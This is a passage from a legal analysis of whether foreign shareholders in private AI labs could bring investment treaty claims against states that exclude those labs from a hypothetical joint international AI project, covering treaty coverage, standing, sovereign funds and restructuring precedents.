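# Investment treaty claims by foreign investors in AI labs excluded from a joint international project

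## How a foreign shareholder can sue a state, and how a joint AI project could lead to a claim

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise certain protections to each other's investors. Most such treaties let investors enforce those promises by suing the state before an international tribunal, and companies have done so for decades over mines, power stations and telephone networks. If several states built frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) in a joint project and barred private labs from competing with it, a foreign shareholder in an excluded lab might use such a treaty to claim compensation from the state that shut the lab out. No such project exists, and there is no known claim of this kind.

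### What the treaties promise

States had signed 3,369 investment treaties by the end of 2025, and 2,661 were in force, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Most are bilateral investment treaties (BITs), and about 500 are broader economic agreements with provisions on investment. Treaties from the 1990s and 2000s still make up most of the total. Of the agreements signed up to 2010, 98% contain clauses that protect investors, compared with 62% of those signed since 2021. A shareholder in an AI lab would therefore quite likely rely on a treaty that predates the lab.

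The state that receives the investment is called the host state, and the investor's own state is called the home state. Two of the host state's promises matter most for an excluded lab.

Expropriation is the taking of an investor's property by the state. Treaties typically allow it only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation. Expropriation is direct when the state takes title to the property, and indirect when a measure leaves title with the owner but destroys the use or value of the investment.

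Fair and equitable treatment (FET) is a state's duty not to treat investors arbitrarily, deny them due process or defeat expectations that the state created. Some treaties make this a standalone duty, while others limit it to the minimum standard of treatment, the narrower protection that customary international law gives foreigners.

Treaties usually also require national treatment, which means treating foreign investors no worse than domestic ones in like circumstances. Some contain exceptions for measures that protect the state's security.

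These promises would matter much less if investors had to enforce them in the host state's own courts, where a judge would apply domestic law and might well defer to the government on security or foreign policy. Investor-state arbitration lets investors take their claims to a tribunal instead. Both sides must consent to arbitration, as ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, explains in its introduction to the system. The state normally consents in the treaty, years in advance, to arbitrate with a whole class of investors. An investor then consents by filing a claim.

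A pending case against Canada shows the route in use. Igor Makarov, a Moldovan billionaire, has been under Canadian sanctions since April 2022. He asked the Canadian courts to take him off the list and lost, and the Federal Court of Appeal described foreign policy as a matter for the executive. Mondaq's *Investor-State Arbitration Used As Battleground Over Russian Sanctions* recounts that he turned to ICSID in January 2026 under a 2018 treaty between Canada and Moldova. He wants C$350 million for his shares in an Alberta company, which he says he can no longer sell or draw dividends from. Canada sanctioned Makarov by name, whereas a ban on training runs would not single out a shareholder, so the merits of the two claims may have little in common. But the route is the same, because in both cases a treaty gives a foreign shareholder another forum for challenging a policy that domestic judges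 would rather leave to ministers.

As Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) point out in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, an investor can bring a treaty claim only if its home state has a treaty with the host state. A pension fund in the host state that owns the same class of shares in the same lab has no treaty to invoke and is limited to domestic remedies.

### From notice of dispute to award

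A case usually starts when the investor sends the host state a written notice of dispute. This begins a cooling-off period in which the two sides should try to settle. The period varies by treaty and usually lasts some months. If the talks fail, the investor files a request for arbitration.

Treaties often let the investor choose among several sets of procedural rules. Many investors choose ICSID, which had registered 1,118 cases by the end of June 2026, 60 of them in the preceding twelve months. According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026 key trends and insights* (2026), 62% of those new cases were based on BITs. The best-known alternative is the UNCITRAL rules, drawn up by the UN's commission on trade law.

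ICSID's secretariat registers every request for arbitration unless the dispute is manifestly outside the centre's jurisdiction, and it does not judge the strength of the claim at this stage. Registration takes on average no more than three weeks after ICSID receives complete papers and the fee, according to its *Overview of an Arbitration*. In most cases the investor then appoints one arbitrator, the state appoints another, and the parties agree on a third to preside. If they cannot agree, ICSID may appoint the third. The tribunal holds a first session on procedure, receives written pleadings, hears the parties and issues its award. Legal Service India, a general legal-information site, puts the average length of a case at slightly more than three years and the longest known case at more than nineteen. AI labs release several generations of models in three years, so the lab in dispute could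 be a very different company by the time of the award.

An award binds only the parties to the case. Later tribunals read earlier awards closely and often follow them, but they are not required to, and there is no supreme court to settle disputed points. So two tribunals can interpret nearly identical clauses differently, and both awards stand.

A party cannot appeal an ICSID award but can ask a new committee of three to annul it. The grounds for annulment are an improperly constituted tribunal, corruption, a manifest excess of powers, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, and a failure to give reasons. A plain mistake of law is not a ground, and national courts have no role in the process. National courts do have a role when the arbitration takes place outside ICSID. An arbitration under the UNCITRAL rules, for example, has a legal seat in some country, and the losing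 side can ask that country's courts to set the award aside.

ICSID awards are also enforced differently from other awards. Every ICSID member state must recognise an ICSID award and enforce its pecuniary obligations like a final judgment of its own courts, as ICSID's *Background Paper on Annulment* notes. For other awards, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which national courts recognise foreign arbitral awards but can refuse on some grounds. Because the ICSID duty to enforce covers only money, a tribunal could order a host state to compensate an investor for a training ban, but no foreign court would have to make the state lift the ban.

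### What a joint project might look like

Published proposals for a joint project differ considerably in how they would treat private labs, and most contain little about the labs' shareholders.

The most sweeping proposal comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The consortium would run a single, highly secure facility, the only place in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size anywhere else. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. That was low even then. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about twenty times as much. The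 MAGIC paper expressly leaves aside the legislation that a ban would need. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium, with an "exclusive mandate" for critical frontier research, and adds a global cap on computing power.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a milder and more detailed design. It is a work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine states would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal. The project would hire one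 or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI, and outside companies could buy non-voting equity in the project.

The model for a joint AI project is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran a commercial satellite network from the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones in the 1980s, and was privatised in 2001. It is therefore a weaker precedent for excluding competitors than for states running a business together.

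Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, and he is unusual in considering litigation. He argues that nationalisation would require either paying the market price, which would be trillions of dollars, or expropriation, which would meet strong legal and political opposition. He considers willing partners safer, partly because they "stave off possible lengthy lawsuits". He is writing about American companies and American law, and does not discuss foreign shareholders with treaty rights.

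States could also restrict private labs before any project exists. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an agreement that caps the computing power used in training, and recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. The fixed period matters to shareholders because shares in a lab that may return to the frontier in five years should be worth more than shares in one that never can.

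### Three ways to exclude a lab

These proposals contain several distinct things that a state might do to a private lab, and a tribunal would not treat them alike.

A state can ban large training runs or require a licence for them. The lab keeps its models, chips and staff and can continue selling its existing products, but it cannot train a successor that matches the most advanced models. The harm to the lab depends on where the limit is set. A lab could still build a wide range of useful products under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent it from repeating a training run from 2022. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower their limit over time, as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

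A licence works in much the same way, with one legal difference. Forethought's draft treaty permits a training run above the limit if the project approves it and can verify that the new model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. A lab that applies and is refused receives a decision on its own case, with or without reasons, which gives its shareholders something more specific to challenge than a general law.

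An exclusive mandate reserves frontier development for the project. If the project works through private companies, someone has to choose which ones. In Forethought's design, the choice of lab is a major decision that requires a two-thirds majority, and the chosen company receives public money for training runs its rivals may not attempt. A mandate that includes one lab and excludes another invites the complaint that the state favoured a competitor, whereas a ban on every lab would at least treat them equally.

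Belfield describes a way to reach nearly the same result without a prohibition. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, until the next generation came out. Other labs could train smaller models or build on the partnership's. A shareholder in one of those labs would find it harder to make a claim, because the lab would have lost access to a supplier but no law would have restricted it. If the chipmaker is in another country, it may also be unclear which state to sue.

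Finally, a state can compel a lab to hand over chips, staff or model weights (the numbers that training produces and that encode a model's abilities). This comes closest to expropriation in the traditional sense. Lightfoot and colleagues list the forced transfer of proprietary information and outright nationalisation among the measures that could lead technology companies to bring treaty claims. Weights and chips are assets that a lab owns or leases, and they can be priced. No company owns its researchers, but their departure can still empty a lab, and under the MAGIC proposal non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left the consortium.

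### The example case

In a hypothetical dispute, host state H joins an international project and bans large training runs outside it. The project absorbs R, one of H's private labs, and excludes R's domestic rival, Lab L. L may no longer train frontier models but can still sell its existing ones. Investor S comes from state T, which has an investment treaty with H. S paid $2bn for 5% of L when investors valued L at $40bn. L was worth $100bn just before the ban and is worth $30bn after it.

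| | Value of Lab L | Value of S's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| When S invested | $40bn | $2bn |
| Just before the ban | $100bn | $5bn |
| After the ban | $30bn | $1.5bn |

The ban has cost S $3.5bn, or 70% of what its shares were worth the day before. The loss is only $0.5bn when measured against the price S paid. S will prefer the larger figure, and H will argue that much of the $100bn reflected expectations that no government had guaranteed.

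H has combined a ban with an exclusive mandate but has taken nothing from L, which helps H. The surviving $30bn also helps H, because most tribunals want to see a near-total loss before they treat regulation as indirect expropriation. The absorption of R helps S, because it shows that H was willing to let a private lab work at the frontier but admitted R rather than L.

These sums are not unusually large for the industry. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed about $900bn in future commitments to buy or lease computing power and infrastructure. Such commitments could make a ban cost shareholders more than the loss of future models alone, because a lab barred from large training runs might still owe money for the data centres it had planned to use for them.

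S would sue H rather than the joint project, because H made the promise in the treaty with T and passed the ban. The project is not a party to that treaty and has promised S nothing. This would be true even if the other members had pressed H into the ban. Suppose the project's members chose R over L by a two-thirds vote, with H in the minority. H would still have to carry out the decision on its own territory, and S's claim would still be against H. S could sue another member state only if S also had an investment there that was covered by a treaty with that state.

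### What there is to go on

There is no known claim of this kind, but the public record is incomplete. UNCTAD's database held 1,463 treaty-based cases at the end of 2025, and the true number is probably higher because parties can keep some arbitrations fully confidential, according to UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026). The count also leaves out disputes in which an investor has announced a claim but not yet begun arbitration (UNCTAD, 2025), so an AI lab's shareholder could be in talks with a government now without appearing in any statistic. However, no joint project exists, so an investor could not yet have a claim over exclusion from one.

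Any assessment of S's chances must therefore rely on indirect evidence. Treaty texts are the strongest, since a tribunal must start from the wording, but they cannot show how arbitrators would apply it to a new industry. Awards show how tribunals reasoned when regulation ruined a cigarette brand or a power station, but they do not bind the arbitrators deciding S's case. A settlement shows what a government was willing to pay to end a dispute, which may depend more on politics than on law. Pending technology cases are the closest in subject, but they mainly show what the claimants allege. The clauses that states have recently added to new treaties, or left out of them, suggest which claims governments fear.

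There are few technology cases, and Lightfoot and colleagues found that most of them do not concern new regulation. The recurring causes are the loss of a concession, a ban or exclusion on national security grounds, and a regulatory or criminal proceeding that reduces the value of the investment. Investors have won some of the concluded cases and lost others. The exclusions on security grounds are the closest to Lab L's situation. Turner, writing in December 2026, cites a claim against the Netherlands for up to $8bn by the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker. That dispute is about control of a semiconductor company, which is quite different from a limit on training runs.

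Much of the commentary on AI claims comes from law firms that represent investors or states in such cases, and it tends to predict more of them. The law firm Cooley published the study by Lightfoot and colleagues jointly with the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, and two of the study's three authors work at the firm. They predict a rise in technology claims and advise companies that treaty protection may take advance planning, which is the kind of work such firms do. Turner, a barrister, wrote his article with the firm McDermott Will & Schulte for company lawyers, boards and investors. These commercial interests don't make their account of the law wrong, and they are careful about the treaties themselves, but their forecasts deserve more suspicion. Some commentators outside these firms also expect AI claims. Eftekhar, who advises the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal,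 writes in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (2026) that investment disputes over AI are "a very likely, if not an already existing, scenario", though he does not name one.

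## Treaty texts: which foreign investors in AI labs could bring a claim

Before a tribunal can consider how H treated Lab L, S must show that it may bring the claim. S needs a treaty in force between its home state and H, H's consent to arbitration, an investment the treaty protects, and a link between that investment and H's territory. S has a suitable treaty, but many real shareholders in AI labs do not, including some of the largest.

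### A treaty in force and consent to arbitration

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as the company's place of incorporation. OpenAI and xAI are American companies too, so the United States is the first host state to check. It has agreed to arbitrate with investors from some countries, including Singapore, South Korea and Oman under trade agreements, and Poland, Ukraine and Argentina under bilateral investment treaties. Investors from Japan, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Australia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have no such treaty right. Canadians had it under NAFTA, the old North American trade agreement, but NAFTA's replacement removed it, and the last window for claims over older investments closed in 2023.

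Japan and the Netherlands have friendship treaties with the United States from the 1950s that protect their investors' property, but only governments can enforce them. If the United States expropriated the property of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, the company would have to persuade the Japanese government to take up its case, ultimately before the International Court of Justice. The government might well be reluctant, particularly if Japan had joined the project that excluded SoftBank's lab.

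Japan is one of the nine founding members in Forethought's design. Of the eight members other than the United States, only South Korea has a treaty that lets its investors bring arbitration claims against the US government. Any other shareholders able to bring such claims would therefore come from countries outside the project.

Finding out who owns the labs is harder than reading the treaties. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic disclosed only two significant shareholders, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, and did not individually name most holders of less than 5%. For the other shareholders, one has to rely on announcements by labs and investors.

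GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, announced in February that it had led Anthropic's $30bn funding round with the investment firm Coatue (GIC 2026). It also co-led Anthropic's $65bn round in May, and its statement lists two other state-backed funds, Temasek of Singapore and MGX of Abu Dhabi, as significant investors (GIC 2026). Zawya reports that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined both rounds and an earlier one. xAI's announcement of its December 2024 round names the Oman Investment Authority, QIA and MGX as investors.

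SoftBank reported that it held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. It also invested in a $110bn funding round in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic as AI giants head* (2026). ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought about 11% of the French lab Mistral AI for €1.3bn in September 2025.

The best-documented small shareholder is SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. It has about 38.6 million shares in Anthropic, roughly 0.3% of the company according to Newspim's *SKT 앤스로픽 지분가치 3.6조~4조, '6조' 기대엔 못 미쳐*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) values the shares at $3.75bn at the close of the first day's trading. SK Telecom had paid around $200m for them.

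| Investor and home state | Lab and known stake | Treaty with the lab's host state | Investor arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Japan | OpenAI, about 11% at the end of 2025 | Friendship treaty of 1953 | No |
| ASML, Netherlands | Mistral AI, about 11% when it invested | None with France | No |
| MGX, UAE | Anthropic and xAI, size undisclosed | No investment treaty | No |
| QIA, Qatar | Anthropic and xAI, size undisclosed | No investment treaty | No |
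| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic, reportedly over $4.5bn invested | US–Singapore trade agreement of 2003 | Yes |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic, size undisclosed | US–Singapore trade agreement of 2003 | Yes |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | Anthropic, about 0.3% | US–Korea trade agreement of 2007 | Yes |
| Oman Investment Authority, Oman | xAI, size undisclosed | US–Oman trade agreement of 2006 | Yes |

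The size of an investor's stake has almost nothing to do with whether a treaty protects it. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), but as American companies they have no treaty to use against their own government. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is worth many times SK Telecom's in Anthropic, but only SK Telecom could go to arbitration. If a ban cut Anthropic's value by 70%, as in the example case, SK Telecom's shares would lose about $2.6bn.

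American shareholders in the technology company Coupang, an online retailer, have already turned to the US–Korea agreement in a dispute with South Korea. But even if investors can bring a claim before a tribunal, the security exceptions in the American agreements in the table might defeat it.

### Britain, France, Canada and China as hosts

If SoftBank's lab were British, SoftBank could bring a claim under the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries that Britain joined in December 2024, because its investment chapter lets Japanese investors arbitrate. Britain also has older BITs with Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Oman that allow arbitration. However, Britain's best-known lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, and Britain has no investment treaty with the United States. Alphabet could bring a treaty claim against Britain for stopping DeepMind's frontier work only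 if it holds the lab through a company in a third country with a suitable treaty.

ASML would have difficulty in France even with a treaty, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Achmea* (2018) that an arbitration clause in a BIT between two member states was incompatible with EU law. Most member states then agreed to terminate their BITs with one another. France also has no treaty that gives Mistral's American backers access to arbitration. A fund from Abu Dhabi or Qatar that bought shares in Mistral could seek arbitration, because France has BITs with the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

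In Canada, two shareholders in the same lab could have different treaty rights. Nvidia and the Japanese company Fujitsu have both invested in Cohere, a lab based in Toronto. Fujitsu can bring a claim against Canada under the CPTPP, but Nvidia, as an American company, has had no equivalent right since NAFTA ended.

China has many investment treaties, though none with the United States. The older ones let an investor arbitrate only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. AsiaPhos, a Singaporean company with phosphate mines in China, lost its case in 2023 because a majority of the tribunal found that the 1985 treaty between China and Singapore did not let it decide whether there had been an expropriation. Some other tribunals have read similar clauses more broadly. China's later treaties, including those with France and the Netherlands and a joint one with Japan and South Korea,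 offer broader consent to arbitration. Foreigners often invest in Chinese technology companies through an offshore company that has contracts with the Chinese business instead of shares in it. This may be a further problem, because a tribunal would have to decide whether those contracts count as an investment.

### What counts as an investment

An ordinary shareholder can usually meet this condition easily. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda, which Lightfoot and colleagues reproduce, covers every asset with the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or an acceptance of risk. Its examples include shares, bonds, loans, licences and intellectual property. Some treaties instead have a closed list, which could leave out less familiar assets. For example, no published award has settled whether data is a protected investment.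 S can avoid that argument because it owns shares in L, and almost every treaty covers shares.

If S goes to ICSID, it must also satisfy the ICSID Convention, which requires an "investment" but does not define one. Tribunals often apply the Salini criteria, from a 2001 decision. The investor must have contributed money or assets, for a substantial duration, at some risk, and in a way that contributes to the host state's economy. Tribunals outside ICSID tend to drop the last requirement.

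S paid $2bn and could have lost all of it, so it meets two of the criteria. Duration depends on how long S has held the shares. The contribution to H's economy is easy to show if S bought new shares and L spent the money on staff and data centres in H. It is less obvious if S bought existing shares on a stock exchange, since the money went to the previous owner. H would probably raise this objection, but it would be a weak basis for dismissing a long-term holder's claim.

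S must also own the shares when the ban takes effect. Abdallah Andraous, a former manager at an insurance group in Curaçao, lost a case against the Netherlands in May 2026 largely for this reason. He had transferred his shares in the group's holding company to a foundation in 2015, and the measures he complained about came in 2018. As Mondaq recounts, he argued that he still had an interest as a beneficiary of the foundation. The tribunal found that he was at most a potential beneficiary, because the foundation's board could decide not to pay him. It also held that a salary and pension from ordinary employment are not an investment, which would rule out a similar claim by a foreign researcher who lost a job at Lab L.

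SK Telecom is considering selling its Anthropic shares. If it sold them before a ban, it would have no claim over the ban, however much it had once owned. It may not be able to sell immediately, because most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing.

Investing through a fund makes ownership more complicated. The internet company Naver reportedly put about $7.5m into an outside venture capital fund to invest indirectly in Anthropic. Naver is South Korean, like SK Telecom, but it may own only an interest in the fund, with no right to any particular shares. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns in *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) that treaty protection does not automatically reach everyone with an economic interest in a fund, and recommends checking each company in the ownership chain separately.

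An investor that holds its stake through its own subsidiaries may still be able to bring a claim if the treaty covers indirect ownership. SK Telecom made its first investment in Anthropic through an American subsidiary, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *앤트로픽 상장으로 최태원 SK그룹 4조 4천억 원 '잭폿'*. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom sets up new AI investment firm* (2026) reports that the company has since set up a unit in the Cayman Islands for AI investments. Neither subsidiary could use the US–Korea agreement in its own name, but the agreement covers assets that a Korean investor owns "directly or indirectly", so the parent company could be the claimant.

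### An investment in the host state, or only trade with it

S owns part of a company in H, so it can easily show that its investment is there. A foreign lab that only sells to customers in H could have serious difficulty showing that it has an investment there.

Suppose the joint project also barred H's businesses from using frontier models made elsewhere. A lab in T with thousands of paying customers in H might lose much of its revenue. If it served them over the internet from data centres in T, H would argue that the lab was an exporter and had never invested in H.

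Two NAFTA cases support H. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, Texan irrigation districts and farmers complained that Mexico had kept Rio Grande water that should have reached them. Their farms and water works were all in Texas, and the tribunal held that NAFTA did not protect investments wholly confined to the investor's own country. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian company developed and made generic drugs in Canada and spent heavily on preparing them for approval by the American regulator. The tribunal treated the planned sales as cross-border trade and found no investment in the United States.

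*Apotex* is the closer comparison for AI. A lab might spend heavily to adapt a model to H's safety rules and still have nothing in H except customers. A local office could change the result. In a case against the Philippines, the inspection company SGS did most of its work abroad, but the tribunal found a sufficient link in its liaison office in the country, where several employees coordinated the work. Lightfoot and colleagues also list local servers, revenue and contracts as possible links, and think any substantial operations or economic effect in the host state would probably be enough. That seems optimistic for a lab that only sells access online, since Apotex also expected American revenue.

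The location of L's data centres could also affect which states S can sue. If L trained its models in M, another member of the joint project, and M enforced the ban there, S might have an indirect investment in M through L's local subsidiary. S could then sue M as well if T's treaty with M covered indirect holdings. A ban by nine states could in principle expose several of them to claims by the same shareholder, although S could not expect to recover the same loss twice.

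### Shareholders who own only a small part

When a host state restricts a lab, a foreign shareholder loses money only because the lab is worth less. In many legal systems, only the lab could sue over that loss. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in *Barcelona Traction* in 1970, when it refused to let Belgium claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that had suffered harm in Spain.

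Investment tribunals have mostly allowed shareholders to claim for harm to their company, because the treaties protect shares as investments in their own right. The leading case is *CMS v. Argentina*. CMS, an American company, owned just under 30% of an Argentine gas pipeline company. During its economic crisis, Argentina stopped the pipeline company from charging tariffs calculated in dollars and adjusted to American prices. Argentina argued that any claim belonged to the pipeline company. In 2003 the tribunal held that international law did not prevent a minority shareholder from claiming separately, and in 2005 it awarded CMS $133m.

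*GAMI v. Mexico* involved a smaller stake. GAMI, also American, owned about 14% of a Mexican sugar company when Mexico expropriated five of the company's mills. The sugar company challenged the expropriation in the Mexican courts, and GAMI brought its own NAFTA claim. In 2004 the tribunal accepted that GAMI could bring the claim but rejected it on the merits, partly because the Mexican courts had ruled for the sugar company and GAMI could not show that its shares had lost all their value. If L sued H at home and won, S might face the same problem.

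The United States does not accept this line of cases for its own agreements. Those agreements, including NAFTA and the ones with Singapore, South Korea and Oman, distinguish between a claim that an investor brings for its own loss and a claim that it brings for a company it owns or controls. In *GAMI*, the United States argued as a member of NAFTA that a minority shareholder may not use the first kind of claim to recover a loss that the company suffered. The tribunal let the shareholder continue anyway, but a later tribunal could decide differently. GIC or SK Telecom should expect the same objection from the United States, and they cannot bring the second kind of claim because neither controls Anthropic.

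An investor with a very small stake has won a claim under the US–Korea agreement. Mason Capital, an American hedge fund, owned about 2% of Samsung C&T when South Korean officials intervened to get a merger approved on terms that were bad for the company's shareholders. In 2024 a tribunal ordered South Korea to pay Mason about $32m. The case shows that a 2% stake is enough for standing, but the merger terms harmed the shareholders directly. A training ban harms the lab first, so *Mason* would not overcome the American objection.

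### State-owned funds

Five of the eight investors in the table are state-owned or state-backed funds. ICSID has jurisdiction over disputes between a state and a national of another state, but not over disputes between two states. A host state might therefore argue that a claim by a sovereign wealth fund is really a claim by the fund's home state.

Tribunals usually decide whether a state-owned company can bring a claim by applying a test from Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who led the drafting of the ICSID Convention. Under the Broches test, the company can bring a claim unless it is acting as an agent of its government or carrying out an essentially governmental function.

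In *CSOB v. Slovakia*, the claimant was a bank in which the Czech state held about 65%. Slovakia argued that the bank was acting for the Czech government, because the dispute arose from the two countries' reform of their banking system after communism. In 1999 the tribunal agreed that the bank had promoted state policy. But it judged the bank's activities by their nature rather than their purpose, found that handling and transferring loans was ordinary banking, and allowed the claim to proceed.

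On this approach, buying shares in an AI lab alongside venture capital firms looks commercial, even if the government behind the fund also wants influence over AI. Temasek should pass fairly easily, since it is a company that owns its portfolio. GIC is a harder case because it manages assets that belong to the Singapore government, which resembles acting as the government's agent. The Oman Investment Authority is a public body, and a tribunal might look closely at what it was doing in the particular transaction.

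These funds may be able to avoid the problem because the US agreements with Singapore and Oman count the state itself as an investor and allow arbitration under the UNCITRAL rules, where ICSID's limit does not apply. A more practical obstacle may be that Singapore or Oman would have to let its own fund sue the United States.

### Moving the shares to another country

An investor not covered by a treaty with the host state can try to gain coverage by moving its shares to a company in a country that has such a treaty. Philip Morris tried this against Australia and failed, and its case is the best guide to when such a move comes too late.

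In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, which would remove logos and put brand names in a standard typeface. At the time, a Swiss company in the Philip Morris group owned the group's Australian business. Australia had no bilateral investment treaty with Switzerland. Its trade agreement with the United States did not include investor arbitration, but its 1993 investment treaty with Hong Kong did.

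In February 2011 Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, acquired the Australian business. It notified Australia of a dispute in June. On 21 November, the day parliament passed the plain-packaging law, it began arbitration under the UNCITRAL rules.

Philip Morris said that the Hong Kong company had in practice controlled the Australian business for years, and that the transfer had other purposes, including tax. It also argued that the law was far from certain to pass at the time of the transfer, since Australia had changed prime ministers and had a minority government. The evidence of earlier control did not convince the tribunal. It concluded that treaty protection was the main purpose of the transfer, if not the only one.

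In December 2015 the tribunal unanimously dismissed the case as an abuse of rights. It held that an investor may not change its corporate structure to gain treaty protection once a specific dispute is foreseeable, meaning there is a "reasonable prospect" that a measure which may lead to a treaty claim will materialise. The government had announced its plan for plain packaging ten months before the transfer and had not withdrawn it, so the dispute was foreseeable even though the vote in parliament was uncertain. The tribunal never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

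Australia won, but the tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay only half of Australia's costs. Those costs came to about A$24m, according to figures that emerged after a freedom-of-information dispute.

Investors may, however, restructure before a dispute arises. ExxonMobil placed its Venezuelan oil projects under a Dutch company in 2005 and 2006, partly to gain treaty protection. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), the tribunal accepted this for later disputes, including the one over the 2007 nationalisation, but not for existing disputes over royalties and taxes.

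An AI investor would therefore probably have to move its shares before a government first makes a firm public commitment to restrict private labs. Researchers' proposals for joint projects are unlikely to make a particular dispute foreseeable. If H announced that it would join a project and stop large training runs outside it, moving the shares the next week would be too late, even if a law were still a year or two away. A leaked negotiating text or an official consultation would be a less clear case, and a cautious investor would not wait for either. Quinn Emanuel, which advises investors on such planning, suggests doing it when they first invest.

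A latecomer might still have one argument. Suppose that H announced a ban on all private labs, S then moved its shares, and a year later H decided to admit R to the project. S could say that H's decision to favour R created a separate dispute, which nobody had foreseen when S moved its shares. *Mobil* gives some support for separating disputes in this way, but H would reply that this one was foreseeable, because any joint project was likely to choose among companies.

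Even a well-timed transfer of shares can fail to secure treaty protection if the new owner is a shell company. Many treaties contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets the host state refuse protection to a company that has no substantial business in the state where it is incorporated and is owned by investors from elsewhere. The US–Singapore agreement has such a clause, so the United States could invoke it if SoftBank moved its OpenAI shares to a Singaporean company with no staff or business there. It could do the same if Amazon moved its Anthropic shares to such a company, because the clause also covers Singaporean companies owned by American investors.

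In *Pac Rim v. El Salvador*, a Canadian mining group moved a subsidiary from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in 2007 and later sued El Salvador over a gold mine under a trade agreement with the United States. In 2012 the tribunal found no abuse in the timing of the move, but it held that El Salvador could deny the Nevada company the agreement's benefits because the company had no real business in the United States. El Salvador could do so even though it had invoked the denial-of-benefits clause only after the arbitration began. In *Plama*, a case against Bulgaria under a different treaty, the tribunal held that a state must invoke the clause in advance, but an investor would be unwise to rely on that ruling.

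### Borrowing an arbitration clause from another treaty

A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause requires the host state to treat an investor at least as well as investors from any third country. Investors have long argued that this lets them use a better arbitration clause from another of the host state's treaties, but tribunals disagree on whether it does. The *Plama* tribunal held that it does so only if the MFN clause leaves no doubt that the states intended it. The tribunal in *Garanti Koza v. Turkmenistan* allowed a British investor to rely on Turkmenistan's consent to ICSID arbitration in another treaty.

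In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Sweden sided with investors, at least in principle. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* describes the case, which Zaza Okuashvili, a citizen of both Britain and Georgia, brought against Georgia over the treatment of his company. The treaty between Britain and Georgia offered only ICSID, which does not hear claims by a person who is also a national of the state being sued. Okuashvili therefore relied on the MFN clause to borrow the choice of forums in Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which includes arbitration in Stockholm. A majority of the arbitrators accepted this. A Swedish appeal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's decision.

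The court held that a state's consent to arbitration must be unequivocal but need not take any particular form, so a state can give it through an MFN clause, depending on the clause's wording. The clause in the British treaty expressly covered Articles 1 to 11, which included the arbitration provision in Article 8. The court then compared the two treaties as a whole and gave more weight to the other treaty's choice of forums than to the British treaty's advantages for investors, which included a shorter cooling-off period. An investor who relies on another treaty's arbitration clause must also accept all its conditions, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeal court to check whether Okuashvili met them.

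The ruling matters beyond Georgia because 121 BITs designate Sweden or its main arbitration institute in some role. But it would do little for most of the investors in the table who lack a route to arbitration. MGX and QIA are not covered by any investment treaty with the United States, so they have no MFN clause to invoke. SoftBank is covered by the friendship treaty, but that treaty does not provide for investor arbitration, whereas both BITs the Swedish court compared did. The CPTPP expressly excludes dispute settlement from its MFN clause.

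The argument might be more useful to an investor in a Chinese lab. If the investor's treaty allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation, the investor could try to use the MFN clause to rely on the broader consent that China has given in later treaties. The result would depend on the clause's wording, and a tribunal sitting outside Sweden could prefer *Plama*.

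## Rulings on regulation that destroys a business: Philip Morris v. Uruguay and the law of indirect expropriation

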